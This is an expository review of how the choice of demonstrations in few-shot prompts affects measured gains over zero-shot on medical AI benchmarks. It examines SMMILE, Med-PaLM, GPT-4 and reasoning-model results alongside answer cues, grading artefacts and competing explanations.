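# Few-Shot Medical Benchmarks: How the Choice of Examples Affects the Measured Gain over Zero-Shot

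## What a few-shot medical test measures

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of clinical or biomedical questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to an AI model and count how many it gets right. Most of the models are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which continue the text they are given. Some also accept images. The prompt is everything given to the model as input. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only an instruction and a question. A few-shot test adds a few solved examples, often five, before the question. Researchers commonly report both scores, and on medical questions the few-shot score is often barely higher. How to interpret that small gain depends on what the examples could have contributed.

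Suppose (the case is invented) that a hospital wants a model to sort referral letters. The zero-shot prompt might read:

> Read the referral letter and state how soon the clinic should see the patient.
>
> Letter: A 71-year-old woman has had a new headache for two weeks and pain in the jaw when she chews. Yesterday she lost the sight of one eye for several minutes.
>
> Answer:

The few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and the letter and inserts two solved letters between them:

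> Read the referral letter and state how soon the clinic should see the patient.
>
> Letter: A 34-year-old man has had the same dull headache on most working days for six years. Examination is normal.
>
> Answer: routine
>
> Letter: A 58-year-old man has had a new headache for a month. It is worst on waking, and he now vomits most mornings.
>
> Answer: urgent
>
> Letter: A 71-year-old woman has had a new headache for two weeks and pain in the jaw when she chews. Yesterday she lost the sight of one eye for several minutes.
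>
> Answer:

Each solved letter is a demonstration. The last letter is the query, and only the answer to the query counts toward the score.

In-context learning means that a model does a task better because of demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set by training). The term comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it met in training. Later usage has been less careful. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn something new. The difference matters for a medical test because a model that only recognises a triage task has learned no medicine from the prompt.

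The few-shot gain is a subtraction, done on the same queries:

few-shot gain = score with k demonstrations − score with none

The gain from demonstrations is measured in percentage points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 78.9% on four-option licensing-exam questions from MedQA with no demonstrations and 81.4% with five, a gain of 2.5 points. The gain can also be negative. In the same study, the older GPT-3.5 fell from 71.6% to 60.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, when given five demonstrations.

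Some papers instead report the gain relative to the zero-shot score, which can make equal gains look very unequal. In *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on clinical text, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 zero-shot to 55.5 few-shot, and the small Llama 3.2 1B rose from 12.7 to 24.4. Both gained 11.7 points, but the relative gain was 27% for Gemini and 92% for Llama.

### Choosing the demonstrations

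The score depends on which solved examples go into the prompt. The simplest approach is to use a fixed set, with the same few examples before every query. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but a poor set hurts performance on every query.

Random selection draws the demonstrations by chance from a pool. Brown and colleagues drew a new batch from the training portion of the dataset for each query, and Nori and colleagues drew five from the whole dataset except the query itself. Different draws can give different scores, so Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, repeated most of their experiments with five random draws and averaged the results.

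Subject-matched selection draws examples only from the question's subject, so a pharmacology question gets pharmacology demonstrations. In retrieved selection, a program computes how similar each item in the pool is to the query and takes the nearest ones. A side effect is that these examples may carry the query's answer. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that on general, mostly non-medical classification tasks, the models' answers closely followed the labels on the retrieved examples, and the most common of those labels was often the correct one.

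Demonstrations can also be expert-selected, meaning that clinicians choose them. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the study that introduced Google's Med-PaLM, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) worked with a panel of clinicians to find the best demonstrations for each dataset. Nori and colleagues later reused those sets. Expert-authored demonstrations are written by clinicians to teach the task in a particular query, as in *SMMILE*, a benchmark of medical image questions by Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025).

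Selecting expert examples is a different intervention from writing them. A clinician who selects examples is limited by the pool, and exam questions are written to test students, not to prepare them for the next question. In the Med-PaLM work, one selected set also had to serve a whole dataset. A clinician who writes examples can create the two or three cases that make one particular query solvable. So even if expert-selected examples turn out no better than random ones, expert-written ones could still be better. However, a clinician writing examples for a query knows its answer and may give it away.

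### What a demonstration can supply

The referral letters show four things that a model might take from a demonstration.

One thing demonstrations show a model is the expected answer format. Without them, a model might reply that a woman needs same-day assessment for suspected giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. That is sound advice, but a marking script that looks for the word "urgent" would score it as wrong. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard" for this reason, and that even people may not know what form of answer is wanted until they see an example.

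The examples also give the model a set of likely answers. From the two solved letters, it can learn that the clinic uses the words "routine" and "urgent". A model that has learned only this will be right about half the time by guessing, if the two labels are equally common. Demonstrations can also accidentally narrow the likely answers further. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) prints a zero-shot and a few-shot prompt for the same report of bleeding in the head. The correct answer, subarachnoid hemorrhage, is also the answer in the first of the two demonstrations. An answer cue is information of this kind, which a model can use without understanding the case.

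Demonstrations may also convey the rule that links case to answer. For example, the clinic might treat every new headache after the age of 50 as urgent and every long-standing one as routine. The instruction does not mention this rule, but a capable model could infer it from demonstrations consistent with it. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish learning a new rule from recognising a familiar task and applying what the model learned in training. In their experiments, on models of that period, recognition did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas learning a new rule improved with both.

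Finally, demonstrations can supply medical facts, but neither solved letter mentions jaw pain or inflamed arteries. A model that connects the woman's symptoms with the danger to her sight must therefore have learned the connection in training. A clinician writing a demonstration for this query could include it, for example by describing another patient with jaw pain and naming the diagnosis, but random selection will supply the relevant fact only by luck. Min and colleagues' influential account of demonstrations lists the format, the set of labels, the pairing of inputs with labels, and the general character of the input text, but not facts about the subject. Their 26 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, paraphrase and everyday reasoning, where a missing fact is less often the obstacle than in medicine.

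### Why one figure mixes them

The few-shot gain adds all of this together. Long and colleagues worked out a way to take part of it apart again. They sort every answer into one of three bins: outside the permitted set of answers, inside the set but in a wording that the marking script misses, or inside the set and readable. Only readable answers can score. With N queries, the gain is then exactly

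gain = (S + F + D) / N

S is the number of right few-shot answers to questions where the zero-shot reply was outside the permitted set, minus the number of right zero-shot answers to questions where the few-shot reply was outside it. F is the same difference for replies that the script could not read. D is calculated from the questions with readable answers in both tests, as the number that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong.

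Suppose two imaginary models each answer 200 queries, and demonstrations raise each model's score by three points, or six more right answers. In the first model, demonstrations make ten correct but unreadable replies readable, but among the readable answers the model loses four more correct answers than it gains (S = 0, F = 10, D = −4). The second model's replies are readable with or without demonstrations, and it corrects fourteen mistakes while making eight new ones (S = 0, F = 0, D = 6). A results table would show the same gain for both, although the demonstrations made the first model worse at choosing answers and the second better.

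Even D combines the effects of the rule, medical facts and answer cues, so it is not a clean measure of medical learning. Answer cues affect it because a model that copies the most common label from its demonstrations will sometimes change a readable wrong answer into a readable right one.

The sources of the gain also depend on the test procedure. Nori and colleagues used a setting in OpenAI's software that pushed the model toward valid option letters, with or without demonstrations, so little or none of their gains came from fewer unreadable answers. In a test that marks free text with a simple script, much of the gain may come from this source. The two figures are therefore not really comparable, though both are called few-shot gain.

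A measurement artefact is a result produced by the test procedure rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. Marking is a common source. In early trials of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that their grader marked correct answers wrong because of how models had formatted them. Small and medically tuned models caused this problem most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a short answer. The researchers rebuilt the grader to accept the option's letter, its text, or both, but it still fails correct answers that appear in the middle of a paragraph. With such a grader, few-shot examples that give only a letter as the answer will raise the score of any model that tends to ramble.

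Those were closed-ended questions, where the model picks from listed options. Open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer, usually need a second language model, called a judge, to mark the answer right or wrong, and judges make errors. Warner and colleagues found that one candidate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was far too lenient when it had to give numerical marks.

Construct validity is the broader question of whether a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A test can be free of marking errors and still lack it. Wu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, had scored 92 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam but only 44.2, zero-shot, on their tasks from clinical practice. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the lower one averages several metrics, some of them harsh. Still, a gap that wide is a reason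 to doubt that exam scores measure skill with patients' records. The few-shot gain raises the same doubt, because people take it to measure in-context learning when it may mostly measure tidier answers.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets, and they differ in how much they leave for a demonstration to supply.

MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) presented in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan; the US test portion has 1,273 questions. MedMCQA, from Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), has about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, across 21 subjects. In PubMedQA, the model reads a research abstract and answers a question with yes, no or maybe, and Singhal and colleagues stress that the answer has to come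 from the abstract and not from general knowledge. In all three, the possible answers are known in advance and a one-sentence instruction can specify the format, so demonstrations have little to add on either count. Warner and colleagues describe the suite that includes these datasets as mostly saturated, meaning that leading models already get most of it right, so there may also be little room to improve on the zero-shot score.

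Image question answering pairs a medical picture with a question about it. *MedMASLab* (2026) describes VQA-RAD as using radiology images, one per patient, with questions such as whether there is evidence of an aortic aneurysm. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes SLAKE, which covers CT, X-ray and MRI scans, and PathVQA, which asks both open-ended and closed-ended questions about pathology images. With open-ended questions, the wording of the answer is again a problem.

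Clinical text tasks use material such as hospital notes, case reports and patients' written consultations with doctors. BRIDGE collects 87 such tasks in nine languages. A model may have to assign a diagnosis label to a note, mark every symptom and disease in it, or convert it into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing. The labelling rule matters more here, because the people who labelled the data decided whether "no chest pain" counts as a mention of a symptom, and even a model with excellent medical knowledge cannot know what they decided without an instruction or an example.

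The small gains on medical benchmarks have three competing explanations. Rabow and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen examples are part of the reason, because they do not demonstrate the task in the query, so the benchmarks do not show what models could do with better examples. A second explanation, which builds on the results of Nori and colleagues, is that the gain really is small, because strong models already have the knowledge and grasp the task without examples. The third, which goes back to Min and colleagues and to Long and colleagues, is that any gain comes mostly from answer format and answer cues, and little from learning how to solve the case.

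## First view: random examples hide what models can do

Many medical datasets mix dozens of tasks. Suppose a query shows a chest X-ray and asks which lung has collapsed. Six examples picked at random from the dataset might include a question about bleeding in a brain scan, another about the organ in the middle of a CT slice, and a third about the size of a heart. A model can learn from these that answers are short, but not that radiologists view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, so the right lung appears on the left, or what a collapsed lung looks like next to a healthy one. A clinician could teach both with two or three pictures. If the six random examples don't change the score, the reason may be the choice of examples and not the model's ability to learn from them.

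A little arithmetic makes the argument stronger. Let q be the probability that a draw contains at least one demonstration of the task in the query, g the average gain when it does, and h the average gain when it does not. Then

measured gain = q × g + (1 − q) × h

If a task makes up 2% of a large pool (the numbers here are invented), six random demonstrations will include it with probability 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. If a relevant demonstration raises the score by 20 points and irrelevant ones have no effect, the measured gain is 2.3 points. If irrelevant ones distract the model and lower its score by 2 points, the gain shrinks to 0.5. A reader of the results table would conclude that the model hardly learns from examples, although one good example would raise its score by 20 points. One example may not be enough, since telling left from right requires a picture of each, and only about 0.6%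 of draws would contain two items on the task.

In *SMMILE*, Rieff, Varma and colleagues (2025) suggest that random selection "may partially explain" why few-shot scores are often so close to zero-shot ones. They compare good demonstrations to the few relevant earlier cases that a clinician consults before an unfamiliar task. *MedICL* (2026), which presents a system for choosing demonstrations for questions about medical images, makes a stronger claim. In zero-shot tests on the open-ended part of VQA-RAD, increasing instruction training from 10,000 to 60,000 items added less than 1.5 points, and the paper concludes that the main limit is now the material in the prompt rather than the model's knowledge. That result alone does not show that better demonstrations would raise scores much. To show that, the same models would have to gain clearly more from good demonstrations than from random ones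 on the same queries.

### The two studies behind the claim

Rieff and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 as examples of random selection. Michael Moor, a co-senior author of SMMILE, worked on both, so he is partly criticizing his own work. The models in both studies are long obsolete.

Moor, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Med-Flamingo*, started from OpenFlamingo, a general model that reads text interspersed with images, and trained it further on 4,721 medical textbooks and 1.3 million captioned images from research papers. They tested both models on VQA-RAD and PathVQA with six demonstrations drawn at random from the training portion of each dataset. They also made a harder set, Visual USMLE, of 618 problems in the style of the US licensing exam, with images, case histories and sometimes laboratory results. For this set, the pool held only ten problems and each prompt only four demonstrations,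 because the texts were so long. Three doctors rated the answers from 0 to 10 for clinical usefulness without knowing which model had written them.

| Dataset | Model | Doctors' rating, zero-shot | Doctors' rating, few-shot | Exact match, zero-shot | Exact match, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | OpenFlamingo | 4.39 | 4.69 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| VQA-RAD | Med-Flamingo | 3.82 | 5.61 | 0.0% | 20.0% |
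| PathVQA | OpenFlamingo | 2.16 | 2.08 | 0.9% | 28.8% |
| PathVQA | Med-Flamingo | 1.72 | 1.81 | 12.0% | 30.3% |
| Visual USMLE | OpenFlamingo | 4.31 | 3.39 | – | – |
| Visual USMLE | Med-Flamingo | 4.18 | 4.33 | – | – |

Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference word for word, ignoring punctuation. It was useless for Visual USMLE, where the reference answers are whole paragraphs.

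On VQA-RAD, random demonstrations raised Med-Flamingo's rating by 1.79, almost half of its zero-shot rating. On the other two datasets its rating barely changed, and OpenFlamingo lost nearly a point on Visual USMLE. The improvement of about 20% that the paper highlights compares Med-Flamingo with the best rival on VQA-RAD, which also had demonstrations, rather than with zero-shot performance. Because the results are so mixed, later papers have cited the study for opposite purposes. Rieff and colleagues name it among the few-shot tests whose small gains may be due to random examples, while *MedICL* cites it as showing that even general few-shot prompting substantially improves answers, as judged by clinicians.

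On PathVQA, exact match rose by 18 points for Med-Flamingo and 28 for OpenFlamingo, but the doctors saw almost no difference, so a single figure can't summarize the gain. The random demonstrations apparently taught both models little beyond how PathVQA words its answers. Better demonstrations might have taught more, but Moor and colleagues suggested that the ratings were low because the models had seen too little pathology in training. They did not try a second way of choosing demonstrations, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

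The other study fits the argument less well. *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) split report writing into two steps. One model extracted the findings from a chest X-ray as a list in a compact code, and GPT-3.5 then turned the list into a report without access to the image. GPT-3.5's demonstrations were pairs of a list and a finished report, drawn at random from the training data. Going from no demonstrations to ten raised BLEU, a measure of shared wording with the real report, from 0.162 to 0.180. RadGraph F1, which measures agreement on the clinical findings, fell from 0.228 to 0.224.

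The choice of demonstrations does not explain that flat clinical score. The first model had determined the findings before GPT-3.5 received any demonstration, and the prompt told GPT-3.5 to rephrase them and add no medical content of its own. Even perfect demonstrations could hardly have improved the diagnosis, though random ones did improve the wording.

Yan and colleagues also tested demonstrations matched to the task. Four radiologists wrote reports in their usual style, and GPT-3.5 received reports by one of them before writing a new one in the same style. Three physicians then tried to pick out the model's report from sets that also included three by the radiologist. They succeeded in 14 of 69 attempts (20%), while guessing would give 25%. So with demonstrations in a radiologist's style, the model could imitate that style passably. Nobody repeated the test with demonstrations by a different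 radiologist, so it is unknown how much the matching contributed.

### How clinicians wrote SMMILE

Neither study, then, compared random demonstrations with better ones. For SMMILE, Rieff and colleagues asked clinicians to write better demonstrations. They recruited 21 experts, of whom 11 followed the instructions and delivered problems. Nine were doctors, with an average of 6.4 years of clinical experience, and two were medical students. Each of the benchmark's 111 problems has one query and 2 to 19 demonstrations, with an average of 3.65, and every query and demonstration has its own image.

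The instructions address the weaknesses of random selection. Contributors were to ask the same question, or a similar one, throughout a problem, for example by repeating "Is there anisocoria?" (pupils of unequal size) with a different picture each time. The demonstrations should be varied, with at least two for each class in a classification problem. Answers should follow one format, such as "Epidural hematoma, left."

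The scores are also affected by an instruction that the query should be hard for existing models to solve on its own. The instructions suggested that contributors with access to GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, try the query on it.

One of the finished problems is to give the diagnosis in a chest X-ray, and the correct answer is "Hydropneumothorax, left", meaning air and fluid around the left lung. The demonstrations include the same condition on the right, air alone on the right, and fluid alone on the right. Random selection would almost never produce such a set of contrasts, but it didn't help much here. The item-by-item records collected by Rieff and colleagues show replies from five image-reading models, and none includes the condition.

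Two of the researchers checked every problem for errors. They made 21 small corrections to spelling and grammar and changed eight problems so that a script could compare answers with the reference word for word. In five of the eight, they added a demonstration. A few of SMMILE's demonstrations therefore serve to help with marking rather than to teach the task.

The contributors supplied images as links to public web pages, many of them on teaching sites such as Radiopaedia. A model may have been trained on some of these images together with their diagnoses, which would raise its zero-shot score and leave less room for the demonstrations to improve it.

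### What the models gained

Rieff and colleagues tested 15 models that accept images. In the open-ended version, the model judge was Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.56 | 49.88 | +17.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.27 | 41.79 | +16.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.90 | 42.59 | +12.69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11.42 | 23.66 | +12.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.90 | 29.58 | +11.68 |
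| MedGemma 4B | 27.73 | 36.86 | +9.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 31.84 | 40.66 | +8.82 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.41 | 24.25 | +7.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.62 | 33.58 | +5.96 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 14.61 | 18.72 | +4.11 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 18.26 | 21.63 | +3.37 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 25.20 | 26.74 | +1.54 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 19.58 | 20.91 | +1.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.18 | 36.17 | −1.01 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 21.65 | 10.19 | −11.46 |

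The paper reports a mean gain of 8.01 points over the 15 models, but the 15 differences in the table average 6.7 points, with the mean score rising from 23.8 to 30.5. Without LLaVA-Med, the average gain is 8.0 points, so the published figure may exclude that model.

The mean is not very informative because results varied widely between models. GPT-4o went from answering a third of the queries to answering half, and four other models gained more than 11 points. Six gained less than 5 points or got worse. LLaVA-Med, an early medical model, lost more than half of its score. Someone who believes in hidden ability can cite the largest gains as evidence that these models could do a good deal more than their zero-shot scores suggested, and that demonstrations brought it out. But the table doesn't include the scores that the same models would have reached with random demonstrations.

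The small loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not be real. The item-by-item records from Rieff and colleagues' work include sample answers to twelve queries, and for three of them Claude's stored answer is an error message because an image in the prompt exceeded the service's 5-megabyte limit. The oversized image was in the third message or later, so the prompt contained demonstrations. If the judge marked such error messages as wrong answers, the few-shot score is too low for a reason unrelated to learning.

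There are also signs that the largest gains come partly from something other than models learning the task from the demonstrations. Rieff and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, which cannot process images, only the text of the problems. Its score rose from 5.32 to 16.53 with demonstrations, a gain of 11.2 points. That is larger than the average gain for the models that could see the pictures, and none of it can come from learning to read them. Picking one of the demonstrations' answers at random would have scored 27.86, which is higher than the scores of seven of the 15 models with demonstrations. Answer cues could produce results like these, and in the closed-ended version, where the answer options are given even without demonstrations, 11 of the 15 models did worse with demonstrations than without.

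The models may have had the ability but needed a different prompt to use it. When the researchers asked five of them to reason step by step about the image before answering, only two improved, by at most 2.3 points, and two others often produced strings of meaningless characters. All five had 13 billion parameters or fewer, so this result may not hold for larger models. In a closer analysis of another five models, including the two largest Qwen models, none answered a single numerical question correctly, with or without demonstrations.

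### Adding one irrelevant example

The view also predicts that bad demonstrations should hurt performance, or at least not improve it. Rieff and colleagues tested this on nine of the open models by inserting one extra item among the clinicians' demonstrations for each problem. The extra item came from anywhere in SMMILE in one version, and from the same medical specialty as the query in the other.

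The nine models averaged 24.92 with the original demonstrations, 22.65 with one random item added, and 22.55 with one added from the same specialty. The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 9.5%, which is the relative drop in this average. Some models lost far more. LLaVA-Med, for example, fell from 10.19 to 1.88 in the same-specialty version.

These nine models averaged 19.2 zero-shot, and the clinicians' demonstrations raised that average by 5.7 points. A single irrelevant item lowered it by 2.3 points, removing about 40% of the gain. If one bad item among four or five can do so much damage, a prompt made up entirely of such items could easily show no gain. This is the best evidence in the SMMILE results for the first view.

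One weakness is that the extra item also makes the prompt longer and adds another image, and nobody added one more good demonstration for comparison. Longer prompts may themselves lower scores. The researchers found that scores often fell below the zero-shot level on problems with many demonstrations, although those were different problems and may simply have been harder. The position of the extra item could matter too, because the last demonstration had an undue influence on the models' answers.

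Rieff and colleagues also conclude from the same-specialty version that choosing examples by specialty can hurt if the examples don't demonstrate the task. That seems right, but their finding that a same-specialty item does slightly more harm than a random one is much shakier. Without LLaVA-Med, the random item does more harm, lowering the other eight models' scores by 1.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the same-specialty item. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved with either kind of extra item, by 2.3 and 3.5 points. With only 111 problems, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

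### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment would replace the clinicians' examples with random ones, for instance from VQA-RAD, and keep the 111 queries and the number of demonstrations the same. Rieff and colleagues did not run it. A gain of 1 point from random examples, compared with 6.7 from the clinicians', would strongly support the first view, while a gain of 5 would largely undermine it. The published results are compatible with either outcome. The test with one added item can't replace this experiment because all the good demonstrations were still in the prompt.

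Comparing SMMILE's 6.7-point gain with the gains on older benchmarks doesn't supply the missing evidence either, because the queries are different. SMMILE's contributors were supposed to choose queries that models found hard, which leaves more room for improvement than ordinary exam questions do. GPT-4o, the closest relative of GPT-4V among the models tested, had the largest gain, as one would expect if the difficulty check had removed queries it could solve unaided. But the check cannot have been very strict, since GPT-4o still had the second-highest zero-shot score. Hard queries may also reduce the gain, since no demonstration will help much if a finding is barely visible in the image.

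The SMMILE paper's conclusion is in some tension with its introduction, which gives random examples as a possible reason for small gains. The researchers also call the gains from the clinicians' examples minimal for most of the models, and conclude that the models cannot properly learn the task even from examples designed to teach it. If so, bad examples were not the main obstacle in the earlier tests. A defender of the first view could reply that weak models lower the average, and that models with the ability, such as GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models, do show it. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows a claim about medical benchmarks in general to a claim about some models.

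Datasets with only one task offer another test of the argument. Every random demonstration shows the task, so q equals 1 and dilution cannot explain a small gain. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that random demonstrations, all wound images with their class, gave "only limited and unreliable gains", while demonstrations retrieved for their similarity to the query gave much larger ones. So the examples had to resemble the query as well as show the task. A broader version of the first view, in which random examples fail because they are too different from the query, is still consistent with this result. But retrieved examples may also contain the query's answer, which a model can copy without having learned anything about wounds.

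A study of skin images is harder to reconcile with this view. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), labelled example images raised the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's medical model, by an average of 3.61 points across four dermatology datasets in the 8-shot setting. In the same setting, a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the features that an image encoder extracts from pictures, beat MedGemma's zero-shot accuracy by an average of 16.4 points. On the eSkinHealth dataset, MedGemma went from 13.35% to 18.15% with demonstrations, and the probe reached 38.80%.

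A classifier built from a handful of labelled images evidently did much better than MedGemma did with the same images in its prompt. This could be called hidden ability, and the study's thesis is that medical models underuse their own image encoders. But choosing better examples, as the first view recommends, may not bring that ability out. On three of the study's four datasets, the largest improvements came from using the encoder to rerank the model's candidate answers.

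### Newer models

All 15 models in the SMMILE paper date from mid-2025 or earlier. The project page of Rieff and colleagues and the item-by-item records list the same 15 and add only the text-only baseline, so neither has scores for models from 2026. The large gain for GPT-4o could be even larger in newer models, or it could have disappeared because they solve the queries without examples.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that the effect of examples still varies widely between models. *MedGPT-oss* (2026), which introduces a medical model of that name, compares six models with and without a single demonstration. On the Patient-trial task, three improved and three got worse. MedGPT-oss's score rose from 48.81% to 55.60%, another model's rose by 21 points, and Hulu-Med's fell from 51.01% to 47.00%. On a second task, which scores the summary section of radiology reports, no model gained as much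 as 0.1 points and one lost 3.5.

Later SMMILE scores will need some care, because the benchmark has begun to appear in training data. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCD*, describe a method for training a small model to use demonstrations as a larger one does. They put every SMMILE problem into their pool of training prompts, then kept only the prompts that the larger model answered correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 37% of the SMMILE queries with no demonstrations, so they overstate their reason for including the benchmark, which was that models "cannot answer the query without first extracting sufficient task information" from the demonstrations. They tested their models on seven other benchmarks, so their results are unaffected, but a high SMMILE score from a model trained this way could reflect memory of the answers.

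*Beyond Single View*, also from 2026, introduces a much larger alternative, MedMultiBench. It has 11,392 expert-curated samples for models that must handle several medical images at once, and in-context learning is one of the four abilities it tests.

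## Second view: the small gain is real because strong models need no examples

Holders of the second view think that even a relevant demonstration would not raise scores much, contrary to what the argument for better examples assumes. Developers now train most models to follow instructions by showing them many tasks stated in words, with good responses. A model trained this way can already interpret a question with lettered options, so an example adds little. On this view, g in the formula from the previous section is close to zero, so it makes little difference how often a draw contains a relevant item.

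Nori and colleagues (2023) stated this view cautiously, writing that choosing examples with experts "may not be necessary to achieve strong performance" in the newest models. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) go further in *LiveClin*, a benchmark built from recent case reports, concluding that well-trained instruction-following models "do not rely on few shot adaptation" to perform well on it.

If this view is right, examples chosen by clinicians should do no better than random ones. The gain should stay small even on hard questions, where models have plenty of room to improve. Models without instruction training should benefit more from examples than models with it.

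### The Med-PaLM prompts

Clinicians selected the demonstrations for *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* in 2022. The MedQA prompt opens with a sentence introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by five solved exam questions. One concerns a pregnant woman who has been taking lithium on and off for bipolar disorder. Another describes a man who had a vivid dream under a fast-acting anaesthetic and asks which neurotransmitter the drug blocks. The answer given for each is just a letter. The team used three demonstrations or fewer for PubMedQA because the research abstracts took up so much of the prompt.

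A fixed set like this can't teach much medicine. The lithium question might help with another one about lithium in pregnancy, but nearly all of MedQA's questions are about other topics.

The clinicians also helped write prompts that gave step-by-step reasoning for each answer. These prompts contain far more medical information than an answer letter alone, but they didn't help Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest instruction-trained model in the study. Its score stayed at 60.3% on MedQA, and fell from 56.5% to 53.6% on MedMCQA and from 79.0% to 77.2% on PubMedQA. The prompts also made the model write out its own reasoning before answering, which could have lowered its scores and offset any benefit from the extra medical information.

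Instruction training made a much larger difference, at least on one dataset. Singhal and colleagues gave the same clinician-selected examples to Flan-PaLM and to PaLM, the model it was made from. On PubMedQA, the largest PaLM scored 55.0% and the largest Flan-PaLM 79.0%. The smallest PaLM scored 34.0%, about what guessing among yes, no and maybe would give, and its instruction-trained version scored 67.6%. Evidently the three solved examples hadn't taught the small model the task, but instruction training had. On MedQA, the largest models differed by only 1.4 points. All these comparisons used examples, so they don't measure how much the examples contributed.

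### The same examples on GPT-4

Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the clinicians' demonstrations, with random ones, and with none. Their results let us compare the effect of choosing examples well with the effect of having any.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Random examples | Clinicians' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 74.71% | 78.63% | 78.24% |
| MedQA, four options | 78.87% | 81.38% | 82.33% |
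| MedMCQA | 69.52% | 72.36% | 71.36% |
| PubMedQA | 75.20% | 74.40% | 74.00% |

The clinicians' examples did better than random examples on one dataset and worse on three. The difference was never more than a point, which could easily be chance, and averaged 0.2 points in favour of the random examples. Random examples raised the score by 2.5 to 3.9 points on the three exam sets and lowered it slightly on PubMedQA.

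So the results better support the claim that the choice of examples doesn't matter than the claim that examples add nothing. The small rise on four-option MedQA means that GPT-4 made about an eighth fewer mistakes with examples.

Nori and colleagues called these "light experiments" and left a deeper investigation to others. They also ran the comparison on GPT-3.5 but reported only GPT-4's scores. The two conditions differed in more than how the examples were chosen. Each query got its own five random examples, while the clinicians' set was fixed for each dataset and was smaller for PubMedQA. The clinicians had also picked their examples for a different model. Most importantly, the result has little bearing on examples written for the query, like SMMILE's.

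One result in the same study counts against this view. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4-base, the model before it was trained to follow instructions and give safe answers. If instruction training makes examples unnecessary, GPT-4-base should have gained more from them than the released model. Across six scores on official practice material for the US licensing exam, the released GPT-4 gained an average of 2.7 points from random examples and GPT-4-base gained 0.1. The released model had the larger few-shot gain in 13 of the paper's 18 results.

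GPT-4-base also had the higher zero-shot score on all six licensing-exam results, so the examples may have helped the released model recover some of the performance it lost in its extra training. This still fits the idea that strong models need no examples, but it doesn't fit the idea that instruction training is the reason. The test procedure probably helped GPT-4-base, because a software setting pushed models toward valid letters and so prevented the format mistakes that a model without instruction training tends to make. Other base models do depend on examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a recent base model, found that the quality and length of the demonstrations can substantially change scores on reasoning tests, both for its own models and for other open base models. Those tests covered mathematics and general reasoning, not medicine.

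GPT-3.5's results are a problem for the claim that the gain is small because the model is strong. With no examples, GPT-3.5 scored only 50.82% on four-option MedQA, 28 points below GPT-4. Random examples raised its score by 2.75 points, hardly more than GPT-4's gain of 2.51, even though GPT-3.5 had much more room to improve. Perhaps examples add little on exam questions, however strong the model is.

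### Reasoning models

The models that replaced GPT-4 work differently. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested it on medical exams with a one-sentence prompt and either no examples, five random ones, or five retrieved for their similarity to the query. They ran each test three times because o1-preview's answers vary from run to run. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, gives the zero-shot scores and the changes in points.

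| Exam set | Zero-shot | Change with random examples | Change with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Medical subjects from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Japanese licensing exam, February 2024 | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 |

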